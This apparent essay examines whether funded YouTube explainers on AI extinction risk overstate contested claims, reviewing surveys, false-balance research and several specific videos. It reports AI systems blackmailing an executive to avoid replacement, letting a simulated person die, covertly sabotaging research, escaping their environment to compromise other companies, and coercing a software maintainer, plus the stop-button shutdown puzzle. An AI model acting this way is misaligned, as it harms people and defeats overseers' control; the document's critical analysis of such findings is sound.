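The Washington Post's story on AI safety influencers, as printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer, states that most AI experts in academia and industry see "no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species". The story doesn't name a survey that found this.

The word "imminent" is the easiest part of the sentence to defend. If the typical LEAP expert expects AGI around the middle of the century, they presumably don't expect superintelligence to kill everyone next year. The London survey also gives the sentence some support, since few researchers were thinking mainly about extinction.

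Neither survey asked about scientific support, though, and a respondent who gives something a 5 percent chance hasn't dismissed it. Perhaps the reporters interviewed many experts and summarised what they heard. The surveys support saying only that most AI researchers worry more about other things, and that the median respondent in 2023 thought the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was small but not negligible.

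The Post's wording has a better argument behind it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that percentages for AI extinction have no data behind them and make a guess sound like a measurement. That's right, in that nobody can count how many earlier civilisations built a superintelligence and survived. But the lack of data is equally a problem for anyone who says the chance is practically zero. It is a reason to describe the numbers as opinions, and AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to think its respondents' forecasts are highly reliable.

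### The argument, claim by claim

"Is AI going to kill us?" is too broad a question to classify as open or settled. The argument behind it contains at least five claims, and the evidence for them varies widely. Here we use the epistemic criterion to decide which claims are open.

| Claim | Standing in December 2026 | What a narrator can fairly say |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is possible | Close to settled | It can probably be built |
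| It is near | Open | It could take a few years or many decades |
| AI systems can act against their developers' intentions | Settled | They already have |
| Superintelligence would by default not share our goals | Open | Nobody knows how to guarantee that it would, and experts disagree about how hard that is |
| Extinction is the default result | Open, but a minority view among surveyed researchers | Some experts expect it, and most who have given a number put the odds much lower |

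**Human-level AI is possible.** The typical LEAP expert gives human-level AI, under a demanding definition, an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, which implies at least an 80 percent chance that it is possible. Human brains also show that physical objects can do intellectual work. A machine wouldn't need true understanding or consciousness to do an accountant's job, though some philosophers argue that a computer could never have either. The claim is not quite settled, because systems that do very well on most tasks could still fall short on the rest.

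Experts disagree about whether AGI is near. If it arrives this century, the middle half of LEAP's forecast runs from 2039 to 2065. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But the employees who signed the July statement wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. These employees know things outsiders don't, although people who work on a technology also have reasons to think it is about to change everything. A narrator can say that AGI might arrive within a few years, but shouldn't present that as certain.

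**AI systems can act against their developers' intentions.** In 2026, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems, as Hendrix notes. OpenAI's agents left their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Nobody can reasonably call the claim hypothetical any more, but it is modest, because even a faulty washing machine does things its makers didn't intend. The agents' conduct is more worrying than such a fault because they took a series of effective steps, but it doesn't show that they wanted power or would have fought to keep it.

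**Superintelligence would by default not share our goals.** People who accept this claim worry that a system could pick up the wrong goals in training and still behave well until it is powerful, and they regard the 2026 intrusions as early warnings. People who doubt it point out that today's systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and mostly do as they are told, and that engineers find and correct failures in weaker systems before building stronger ones. The disagreement is largely about whether methods that work on systems people can check will keep working on systems they can't.

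"By default" adds to the confusion because it might mean either what would happen if nobody tried to align the system or what will happen if companies continue roughly as they are. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has just joined its board, wrote that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", as Axios reported. His prediction would not apply if alignment improved enough. Evan Hubinger's comment was bleaker. He said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Someone can agree with both and still think there is time to make a plan.

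The claim that extinction is the default result means that it will happen unless something unusual prevents it. This is stronger than calling extinction possible, or even one of the largest risks people face. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe it, and their arguments deserve an answer, but most people who have given a number disagree. The median in the AI Impacts survey was 5 percent for extinction and permanent disempowerment combined, so the figure for extinction alone would presumably be lower. Even Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton, whose warnings made headlines, have given figures much closer to 10 percent than to 90.

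Forecasting tournaments support the same conclusion. Saeri and colleagues cite one that put the chance of AI causing extinction this century at roughly 3 percent. That was the median estimate of the tournament's AI specialists in 2022, while its superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. These low figures deserve some suspicion because both groups underestimated AI's progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the specialists 8.6 percent.

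Separating the claims also shows how people with large doubts can still be frightened. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance of superintelligence this century, a 50 percent chance that it wouldn't share our goals, and a 25 percent chance that this would lead to extinction. Multiplying these gives a 10 percent chance of extinction. This person thinks extinction probably won't happen, but still has good reason to want the problem taken seriously. A film that represented this view accurately would convey both worry and uncertainty.

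### Doubts that 2026 settled

In mid-2024, a researcher in the London survey worried that people didn't realise that "current AI is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Many informed people at the time doubted that such methods would ever produce original ideas. A 2023 explainer would have been right to present this as an open question.

In August and September 2025, LEAP was still asking its experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions with a million-dollar prize for each. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* A film that now tells viewers that AI can only rearrange what people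 have already written is misinforming them, though people can still argue about the word "intelligent".

Forecasts sometimes start to look outdated before the survey collecting them closes. When LEAP's round opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability took a skilled person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. Experts have adjusted their views somewhat. Those who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. Superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much.

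None of this settles whether a superintelligence would share our goals or whether extinction would follow. It does make it more plausible that powerful AI is near, which affects how urgent those two questions are. Future findings could also settle questions in a reassuring direction. If engineers found a reliable way to check what a system is aiming at, and it worked on one model after another, a film that ignored it to keep viewers frightened would be as outdated as one that still said AI only parrots text.

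Outdated claims are awkward to handle on YouTube, because a video from 2017 can appear next to one from last week. Creators can't be expected to remake every old video, but pinning a comment that notes what has changed takes little effort. These comments would be most useful on videos that confidently reported what AI could not do.

### False balance

Balance means giving each serious position the attention its support warrants. False balance gives a poorly supported position the same standing as a well supported one. It is usually well intentioned, since reporters learn to seek out the other side, and they can find someone to speak for it even when its support is weak.

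In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff measured the effect in a sample of 636 articles on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and The Wall Street Journal. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation alone explained it. Climate scientists were nowhere near evenly divided, so a reader could have followed the subject in these papers for years and come away with the wrong idea of what scientists thought.

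The habit faded. Lucy McAllister and colleagues examined newspaper coverage from 2005 to 2019 in five countries and found that about nine in ten articles accurately represented the science of human-caused warming.

Sharon Dunwoody, who studied science journalism, recommended an alternative called weight-of-evidence reporting. The reporter finds out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tells the audience, without having to decide who is right. The report can still include dissenters if it identifies them as such. Experiments suggest that the choice of approach matters. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke found in 2013 that people who read a "balanced" article on the long-discredited link between vaccines and autism became less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided.

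Telling viewers how many experts hold each view may not be enough to show them how much the experts agree. Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Those who also read a comment from each side were worse at telling the questions on which nearly all the economists agreed from the ones that divided them. An AI video that briefly shows a survey result and then spends five minutes with one guest from each side could have the same effect.

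Climate reporting is only partly a model for reporting on AI. By 2002 climate scientists had temperature records, ice cores and physical theory, so a reporter could describe the evidence and expert opinion together. That approach works for the claims about human-level AI and about systems acting against intentions. A film would be falsely balanced if it gave equal time to someone who denied that AI systems ever do things their developers didn't intend. On extinction, there is far more opinion than evidence, and the honest course is to show how widely opinions range and why.

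A debate between two guests represents expert opinion badly. If one says that we will all die and the other calls the idea silly, viewers will probably conclude that experts hold one of those two views. The median researcher in 2023 held neither, and put the chance of everyone dying at 5 percent. That figure is a probability, not the share of researchers who are worried. It would be a mistake to give the worried side 5 percent of a film's running time, because someone who sees a 5 percent chance of everyone dying is on the worried side.

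### One-sided and two-sided messages

Creators might expect balance to make a video less convincing. Psychologists have tested this since the Second World War by comparing one-sided messages with messages that also mention the other side.

In early 1945 the US Army wanted soldiers to expect a long war against Japan. Carl Hovland and colleagues gave some soldiers only the arguments that it would last at least two more years after Germany's defeat, and gave others those arguments along with reasons it might be shorter. Overall, the two programmes were about equally persuasive. The one-sided programme worked better on men who already agreed, and the two-sided one worked better on men who had expected a short war. Both persuaded soldiers of a claim that proved false when Japan surrendered that August.

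Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis then asked how long such persuasion lasts. In 1949 they told students that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years, again with or without the opposing arguments. Some students later heard a message arguing the opposite. Of these, the students who had first heard both sides already knew the objections and weren't impressed by them. 61 percent of them still held the belief firmly, compared with only 2 percent of those who had first heard one side.

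Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis and Daniel O'Keefe's larger one from 1999 pooled dozens of such experiments. Both found that the effect of mentioning opposing arguments depends on whether the speaker refutes them. Messages that refute them are slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages. O'Keefe put the average correlation at about 0.08, which is roughly the difference between winning over 54 people in a hundred and winning over 46. Messages that mention opposing arguments without answering them are slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of about −0.05. Advertising is a partial exception, since an advertiser who admits a small flaw may gain credibility without losing sales.

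A funder who wants viewers to worry therefore does best to include the objections that the script can answer and leave out the ones it can't. The video then looks balanced, and viewers will tend to find it more credible. It may also make them harder to persuade later, even by someone who is right. Ranalli's students, who could rebut every standard challenge to their religion, had been prepared in much the same way.

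To be balanced, a film about extinction should instead include the best objection its makers know of, especially if they have no complete answer to it, and should admit when they don't. Going by O'Keefe's average, this would make the film slightly less persuasive. The effect is small enough that a creator who says they can't accept it probably hasn't looked at the numbers.

A creator can do all this and still take a side. Bryan Warnick and D. Spencer Smith, writing about schools in 2014, called one version of this "soft-directive teaching". The teacher says which view seems right and why, gives the other views a proper hearing, and doesn't grade pupils on whether they agree. YouTubers don't grade their viewers, so only the first two conditions apply to them.

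### Who owes viewers balance

Asking every video to be balanced would ruin many good ones. A ten-minute explanation of why a robot might resist its stop button has no room for the economics of automation. Broadcasting regulators have usually not required balance in every programme. From 1949 to 1987 the US Federal Communications Commission required stations to give contrasting views on controversial issues a reasonable hearing, but it judged their programming as a whole. In Britain, Ofcom lets broadcasters achieve due impartiality within one programme or across a series.

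Judging whole channels makes sense for subscribers but, as with Hank Green's sponsored episode, does little for people who watch one video and leave.

One-sided videos can balance each other if some stress the risks of AI, others play them down, and viewers compare the two. Courts work this way, with each lawyer arguing one side as strongly as possible, but a court also makes sure that both sides have a lawyer and that the jury hears both. Nobody makes sure of either on YouTube, and selective funding can make the mix of videos more lopsided.

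Expectations should therefore differ for individual videos, channels and funders. Every video should at least avoid misreporting how contested its main claims are, which takes one sentence. A channel that regularly covers the subject has room to present its opponents' best case, and should link to it where newcomers will find it. Creators can't be responsible for what everyone else publishes, but a funder that supports 30 projects can see all of them and is best placed to notice if they all reach the same conclusion.

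Some people who fear an AI catastrophe would say that this standard of balance is too strict, and that a warning need not include the case against itself. Even the median estimate from 2023, 5 percent, implies an expected loss of about 400 million people. Axios compared the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would want to hear that at once, without waiting for a debate. Waiting for experts to agree could also mean acting too late, and a careful film that few people watch may do less good than a blunt one that reaches millions.

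This is a strong argument for making the films, giving them prominence and opening with the danger, but a poor one for overstating how likely the danger is. The 400 million figure is already the stakes multiplied by the odds. Inflating the odds because the stakes are high counts the stakes twice, and viewers can't correct for this because they don't know how much the odds were inflated.

An exemption from balance for extreme stakes would also cover nearly everyone in the debate. President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his administration treats slowing down as a danger. Others think that delaying AI means delaying cures for diseases that kill millions of people a year. If enormous stakes excused one-sidedness, a super PAC's creators could leave out the risk of extinction as freely as ControlAI's could leave out the reasons to doubt it. Warnings are also only useful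 while people believe them, and after enough false alarms people may stop listening.

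## Do funded explainers present contested claims as settled?

Funded explainers mostly don't explicitly present contested claims as settled. The narrators of well-known AI explainers often say "might", "probably" or "we don't know". Their more common fault is leaving out the best reason to disagree. Viewers who hear that AI will kill everyone can ask how the narrator knows, but they are less likely to notice a missing counterargument.

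### How to check a script

For each main claim in a script, it helps to note how the narrator words it, whether the strongest objection appears, and whether the makers corrected any mistakes that people pointed out. A narrator can assert a claim ("AI will take over"), attribute it ("Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI may take over") or hedge it ("AI might take over"). A narrator who only attributes claims can still take a side by quoting five worried experts and nobody else.

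The comparison covers five videos in quite different formats: Robert Miles's 2017 tutorial on the stop button, two films by Rational Animations, one by Kurzgesagt, and AI in Context's film about *AI 2027*. Scripts or transcripts of the last four are public. For Miles's tutorial, the comparison uses the argument, not the exact wording.

Five videos can't show how often funded explainers mislead people. These weren't a random sample, and creators who publish their scripts are probably more careful than those who don't. The comparison also can't show that funding changed anything, because that would require similar unfunded videos. A script leaves out the music and most of the pictures, which may frighten viewers more than the narration does.

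None of the five comes from the AI industry or its allies, so they can't show which side is more careful. The closest industry-side equivalent on record is the message that Build American AI reportedly wanted TikTok creators to deliver, that safety rules would make the United States lose the technology race. By the same test, that message presents a prediction about a disputed policy as fact.

### The default path

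Arthur Frost and Andrea Miotti built their script for Rational Animations and ControlAI around a line on a graph. The line starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which could answer short factual questions, and rises to systems that can do anything a person can do on a computer. The narrator extends it to superintelligence and finally to "incomprehensible machine gods".

The narrator says "We're not sure" when this would happen, and that the future could "certainly" go differently. But if companies keep building AI the way they do now, the narrator says, extinction "looks like the default path".

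Each phrase is defensible on its own, but together they leave viewers fairly sure that AI will kill them unless somebody steps in, though unsure when. The narrator says people would "probably" go extinct if machine gods arrived, and the word "default" suggests that they will arrive. Viewers would not guess from the film that the median researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent.

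The narrator quotes the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, then asks why so many scientists, chief executives and world leaders "expect this". "This" may only mean AI that could kill everyone, but many viewers will take it to mean extinction. Signing the statement didn't commit anyone to expecting extinction, because people can want to reduce a risk without expecting the outcome.

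The script is least cautious about how AI would speed up its own development. Once AI can do any computer work that people can, the narrator says, self-improvement "will happen very easily". That's plausible, but the narrator doesn't mention that AI research also needs chips and experiments that take time to run, which even a million copies of a brilliant researcher would have to share.

Frost and Miotti answer two common doubts. Some people say that AI isn't really thinking. The narrator replies that it doesn't need to, since chess programs beat world champions whether or not they understand chess. Others expect progress to stall, and the narrator replies that people have wrongly predicted this for years. That reply looks stronger after AI's results in mathematics in 2026 than it did when the film came out.

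Both doubts concern whether powerful AI will arrive. The film leaves out the main doubt about whether it would be dangerous, which is that AI systems learn from so much human writing that training might give them something close to human aims. The narrator comes closest to addressing this when noting that AI assistants usually refuse to explain how to make bombs, but are "not that resistant". This is a poor reply, because an assistant tricked into explaining bombs is still doing what a person asked. The example shows that AI can help bad people, not that it has bad aims of its own.

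The narrator argues more convincingly that people have so far only had to control systems weaker than themselves, whose deception they can catch, and that this will change. This answers critics who expect engineers to fix problems as they come up, but not those who think capable systems may have roughly the same goals as we do.

One reader on LessWrong raised almost exactly this objection, arguing that a model that learns from human stories would probably take on a recognisably human character, and that great intelligence needn't turn it into a psychopath. Others replied with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind of any intelligence can have any goal. The thesis may well be true, but it is only about which minds are possible. The film doesn't discuss which kind of mind training produces, which is the real point of disagreement.

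Instead, viewers get a comparison with animals. The narrator says people drove many species extinct because they were busy reshaping the world and sparing those species wasn't worth the effort. Other explainers use the same comparison. In AI in Context's film, humanity dies out for the reason "we killed off chimpanzees to build Kinshasa", and Kurzgesagt's narrator says people haven't been kind to less intelligent beings. The comparison vividly shows that a powerful creature can do terrible harm through indifference. But AI developers have some influence, however unreliable, over what their systems want, while chimpanzees had none over what people would come to want. The comparison works only if that difference doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute.

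### The universal approximation theorem

While arguing that AI can reach human level, the narrator says that "fundamental principles of computation" suggest a large enough model should be able to do any intellectual task people can. The universal approximation theorem appears on screen at that moment.

The theorem is about functions, which are rules that turn inputs into outputs. Take any continuous function *f*, meaning one whose output doesn't jump when the input changes slightly, over a closed and bounded range of inputs. Then choose the largest error you will accept, ε. The theorem guarantees that some neural network with a single hidden layer stays within that error everywhere in the range:

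|*f*(x) − Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)| < ε

Each term in the sum is one artificial neuron. The numbers aᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ are adjustable, and σ is a fixed curve, which can be almost any shape that isn't a polynomial. If σ is S-shaped, for example, one neuron can switch on when the input passes 2, and another can cancel it when the input passes 3, which leaves a bump between the two. Enough narrow bumps of the right heights will trace any continuous curve, much as the bars of a bar chart do.

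That is a real result, but it doesn't support the narrator's claim. Readers on LessWrong pointed out that polynomials and sums of sine waves can also approximate any continuous function, which doesn't mean that a large enough polynomial could run a company. The theorem guarantees that suitable numbers exist, but not that training will find them or that a network that has learned its examples will do well on new ones. Doing well on new examples, called generalisation, matters far more to how capable an AI system is.

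Another problem is that, in the worst case, the number of neurons the theorem calls for grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes the network about as big as a table listing the right answer for every possible input. For a program that reads a handwritten digit from a picture of 28 by 28 black or white pixels, that table would have 2⁷⁸⁴ entries, or about 10²³⁶, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Real networks read digits with a tiny fraction of that many neurons, and the theorem doesn't explain how.

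One reader suggested a better argument. A neural network of reasonable size can do anything a computer can do efficiently, because engineers can arrange its neurons to copy the computer's circuits. If a computer could do the brain's work efficiently, some network of reasonable size could too. This removes the problem of size but doesn't show that training would find the network.

The narrator's conclusion is probably still correct, because there are other reasons to think human-level AI is possible. But viewers came away thinking that mathematicians had more or less proved it.

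The first reader to complain called the use of the theorem dishonest, then withdrew the word after another reader suggested that the makers might be confused. Rational Animations eventually replied that the criticism seemed broadly correct and that it had made an honest mistake. The script's main author still disagreed when the channel last asked. The channel also said that it tries hard not to mislead and that its scripts and storyboards go through several rounds of feedback.

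There's no reason to doubt this. ControlAI had also commented on several drafts. People who already accept a conclusion are probably worse at noticing when an argument for it doesn't work. An outside mathematician with no interest in AI risk might have caught the error quickly.

### "Every top AI company"

The narrator also says that Nobel Prize winners and "the founders of every top AI company" have warned about extinction. A reader replied that they knew of no such statement from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Rational Animations called this fair. The writers had drafted the line before DeepSeek became a top lab and hadn't noticed that it needed changing.

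The slip was small and the channel admitted it promptly, but the line would have been easy to get right. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement, so the narrator could have named those three. Viewers could have checked three names more easily than "every", which requires them to decide which companies count and then find out what each founder has said.

Both admissions appeared in a discussion on LessWrong, which few of the film's viewers are likely to read. YouTube doesn't let creators swap a new recording into a published video, so viewers will see a correction only if it is in the description or a pinned comment.

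### How one script treats Yann LeCun

Rational Animations was more precise in an earlier film about the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The writer jai named the same three companies as the ones whose leaders were concerned. Two of the prizewinners, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had warned in May 2023 that AI might kill people on an enormous scale. The third, Yann LeCun, called those who saw a severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers" and said that people terrified of human-level AI rarely build AI models.

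After quoting all this, the narrator calls LeCun highly accomplished but says it is clear that "he's misrepresenting the field whether he realizes it or not". The narrator cites LeCun's two fellow prizewinners and the leaders of the three companies as evidence, and concludes that there is no consensus among researchers that AI is safe.

That conclusion is right, but it answers a claim LeCun doesn't make in either quotation. He said that terrified people are *rarely* the builders, which is a claim about proportions that only a survey could test. The examples of two prizewinners and three companies would only disprove a claim that builders are never terrified. When O'Donovan and colleagues later asked thousands of researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk. LeCun may have understood how the typical researcher felt better than the narrator allowed, even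 though the scaremongering remark was unfair to Hinton and Bengio.

Viewers also aren't told why LeCun isn't worried. He has argued that evolution produced the urge to dominate, that machines needn't have it, and that engineers can build limits into a system's objectives. One sentence on this would have let viewers consider the arguments about AI rather than just who is on which side.

In the script's defence, jai set out to rebut only the idea that AI risk is a fringe worry that real experts ignore, and acknowledged that people could raise other objections. Most of the quotations are also fair, and in one of them Anthropic allows that making advanced AI safe might turn out to be very easy. The script goes too far near the end, where the narrator says that a growing share of experts are echoing Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control. The narrator gives no figure for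 that share, and an expert can worry about a danger without predicting it.

### The critics in AI in Context's film

Most of the alarming material in *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), a video released in July 2025, comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario written by others. Aric Floyd retells the scenario, including both of its endings, then says it is "very unlikely" that events will go exactly as it describes. The full narration, which 80,000 Hours also published in a podcast, includes several critics, and Floyd says that viewers shouldn't accept the scenario uncritically.

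That is more than the ControlAI script offers, but none of the critics says that AI might become very powerful and still not be especially dangerous. One says that people have been wrongly announcing human-level AI for 12 or 15 years and that it will take at least another decade, probably much longer. Another expects AI to take longer than it does in the scenario to go from automating research to vastly surpassing people. The only critic who addresses whether AI would turn against people finds the story too cheerful, and calls its happy ending a fantasy because it makes AI so easy to align with human aims.

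Floyd then tells viewers that "none of these experts are questioning whether we're headed for a wild future". He says they disagree only about whether today's kindergartners will finish college before it arrives. That may well be true of the people in the film, since the team chose them, but viewers could easily think it describes experts in general.

The line is a fair summary of expert opinion on timing. Children who were in kindergarten in 2025 will finish college around 2042. The typical LEAP expert would expect them to graduate before AGI arrives, though not with much confidence.

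Floyd's first takeaway is harder to defend. He says it is starting to look as if "no grand discovery, no fundamental challenge" stands between us and AGI. He hedges this slightly, but viewers don't hear that about three quarters of the AI researchers in one survey thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The omission matters because the urgency of the rest of the film depends on AGI being close.

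The film also gives little idea of how much the scenario's dates depend on guesswork. In the interview that followed it on the podcast, which 80,000 Hours also published as a transcript, Luisa Rodriguez asked Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, how superintelligence could build a robot economy so quickly. He said his team had started with how fast economies changed during the Second World War, then guessed that superintelligence might manage the change about five times faster, partly because Elon Musk seems to build companies perhaps twice as fast as other industrialists. Kokotajlo was open about this, and added that it could go faster or slower. This is a reasonable way to guess, but a viewer who hears events dated to the month might assume the dates rest on firmer evidence.

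Floyd introduces the scenario as "thoroughly researched" and Kokotajlo as "very early and very right" about AI. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions deserve credit, but a good record makes a guess more credible and it is still a guess. One critic of the film complained that viewers weren't told how much the conclusions depend on the authors' intuitions.

AI in Context reviewed its first two films after they came out. The factors it listed as most important were about attracting viewers, and included cinematic visuals, emotional weight, citing serious researchers, and a presenter who seems earnest and neutral. The team reported that some viewers had complained that the *AI 2027* film was alarmist or too speculative, but its own main regret was having been too indirect.

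The third film, on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more direct, and according to 80,000 Hours it also gave more room to disagreement. Floyd interviewed Nate Soares for five hours and says in the film where the team agrees and disagrees with the book. The other guests have a range of views about the book and include Representative Bill Foster, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump.

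### Kurzgesagt's hedges and Miles's conditions

Kurzgesagt's *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024) is the most openly uncertain of the four films. The narrator admits to "massively oversimplifying" how AI learns, and says that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might take months, years or decades. "We simply don't know," the narrator adds. "This is all speculative." Near the end, the narrator presents both a wonderful future and a terrible one as possibilities.

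The makers seem to have added some of this caution late. Kurzgesagt publishes source notes that quote the script line by line, and they differ from the finished narration, whose subtitles are on the language-learning site VoiceTube. In the notes, some researchers fear that runaway self-improvement "may be inevitable and worse: incredibly fast". The finished film drops "inevitable" and adds the sentence about speculation. It also drops a line calling it scary that AI could suddenly match people. But the finished narration is less cautious in one place. It predicts that progress "should speed up a lot" once AI can do AI research, where the notes have only a question about what would happen if AI made itself smarter.

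Kurzgesagt also left some disagreement out of the film that it acknowledged in the notes. The narrator says that most AI researchers expect AGI this century. The notes cite surveys to support this, including one of 289 researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. They also mention researchers who think AGI will take much longer or can't happen, and cite the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland, who argues that it is impossible in principle. The notes give a fairer account than the film, but presumably few people open them.

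Some of the film's overconfident claims make AI seem less alarming. The narrator says flatly that ChatGPT doesn't understand what it writes, but philosophers and computer scientists still argue about whether it does.

Two of the three experts Kurzgesagt thanks for feedback, Miles and Kokotajlo, are known for warning about AI. Kurzgesagt says that Open Philanthropy, a sponsor of the channel, had no influence on the film. Even if that is true, the film could still favor the funder's views if most of its reviewers share the funder's concerns. Kurzgesagt also had a commercial incentive, since the video's description invites anyone scared of an AI takeover to buy a "Survival Kit for the Future" from its shop.

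Miles's stop-button tutorial avoids most of these problems by claiming less. He tells viewers only that his tea-making robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, not that AI will resist. Someone who rejects the assumption behind the puzzle can still learn from it. In the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, the host Soroush Pour credits him with going much deeper into the technical side than many educational resources. That depth probably makes it easier to be fair, because a narrator explaining one mechanism doesn't have to predict how AI development will turn out.

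### From "blackmail" to "murder"

A video's title can mislead people even when its script is careful, and far more people see the title than watch the video. Drew Spartz turned an unpopular video about an Anthropic experiment into a hit by changing "blackmail" in its title to "murder". Both words describe events in the experiment, but it was a simulation.

In the blackmail scenario, a model working for a fictional company learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down and replace it. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the replacement was less aligned with the model's values, which in some versions included a primary goal of serving American interests. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune (2025) had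 reported the month before that, in an earlier version of the test, the researchers left the model only two real options, blackmail or accepting its replacement.

The "murder" claim came from a stranger scenario, in which the executive was trapped in a server room running out of oxygen and an automatic alert to the emergency services had to pass through the AI. The model's job included cancelling alerts it classed as unimportant. SFist (2025) reported that most of the models let the executive die. Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived".

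Spartz didn't exaggerate by choosing the word "murder". *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up study by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), also uses it for the scenario. But the victim was fictional, and nobody can tell that from the video's title. If the narrator explains this in the first minute, viewers are misled only briefly. If the explanation comes late or never, many will come away believing that an AI tried to kill a real person.

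Lawyers can overstate the result too. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concluded that current models have "virtually no hard red lines" when it comes to preserving themselves or reaching their goals. The experiment doesn't quite show that, since three of the models each refrained from blackmail in about one run in five. The researchers had also built the scenarios to make harmful behaviour tempting, so the rates don't show how often it would happen in an ordinary office. But they also warned that such limited scenarios might underestimate how far models would go.

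A creator covering the experiment today would have more to report. Lynch and colleagues say Anthropic has since made substantial progress in reducing the behaviour in the blackmail tests. They also describe a real case of attempted coercion, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software, to pressure the volunteer into reversing a decision to reject its code.

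A headline could easily misrepresent their results. In one simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one. The other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs. The headline "AI sabotages its own researchers" would be true of Gemini but badly misleading about most of the other models.

Species earns its own money, and earns more when its videos get more views, so Spartz didn't need a donor to ask for the new title. He told the Frame fellows that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". But one retitled video doesn't prove that alarming titles always get more views, and AI in Context found that grabby words in its titles didn't necessarily do better.

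### Errors, omissions and fair simplifications

| Video | Main contested claim | How the narrator puts it | Strongest objection | Known errors and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles on the stop button | A machine with a fixed goal would resist being switched off | Conditional on the robot's goal | Viewers can see the assumption and reject it | None known |
| Rational Animations on the Turing Award winners | A growing share of experts expect machines to take control | Asserted, after many attributed quotations | LeCun's conclusion appears without his reasons | Minor wording edits only |
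| Kurzgesagt on AI | AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence | Hedged | Doubts about AGI appear only in the source notes | Says that algorithms "write their own code", with no known correction |
| Rational Animations with ControlAI | Extinction is the default path | Hedged on timing, close to asserted on the outcome | Missing | The theorem and "every top AI company", both admitted on LessWrong |
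| AI in Context on *AI 2027* | AGI is near, and people won't be ready | The story is attributed, the takeaways only lightly hedged | Critics of the timing appear, but nobody who doubts the danger | None known |

The errors are few, and the makers admitted the two clearest ones. Neither changes the conclusion of the ControlAI film, since human-level AI is probably possible even without the theorem, and the leaders of three top companies did speak out.

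A simplification is fair if the missing detail wouldn't change what viewers conclude. When Floyd says that an AI system "wants" something, he adds that he doesn't think the Volkswagen Group is alive, but he does think it wants less regulation. Viewers understand what he means without the film having to explain consciousness. Drawing AI progress as a single rising line is also fair, as long as nobody uses it to predict a date.

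Kurzgesagt's statement that machine learning lets algorithms "write their own code and improve themselves" is a worse simplification, despite the narrator's warning. Training mostly adjusts numbers inside a program whose code stays the same. The difference matters because AI does begin to improve itself later in the film, and viewers who think all machine learning works that way will find this step less remarkable than it is.

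The omissions matter most, because they leave viewers with the wrong idea of what experts disagree about. A viewer who watched all four films would know that people argue about when AGI will arrive, but would hardly suspect that some informed people expect it and aren't very afraid of it. The makers could mention this view without agreeing with it. Frost and Miotti could have had the narrator say, "Some researchers think AI that learns from us will mostly want what we want. Here's why we aren't counting on it." That takes about ten seconds, and they would then have had to give a reason.

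## The critics' argument, premise by premise

Some critics would say it is no accident that these films leave out the best reason not to be afraid. They think the omission follows from who pays. People on the right, on the left and inside the AI safety movement all make accusations of this kind, but few of them set out the whole argument. It has five premises:

1. A few like-minded donors supply most of the money.
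2. The money changes what the public hears.
3. What the public hears is misleading.
4. The audience doesn't know who is paying.
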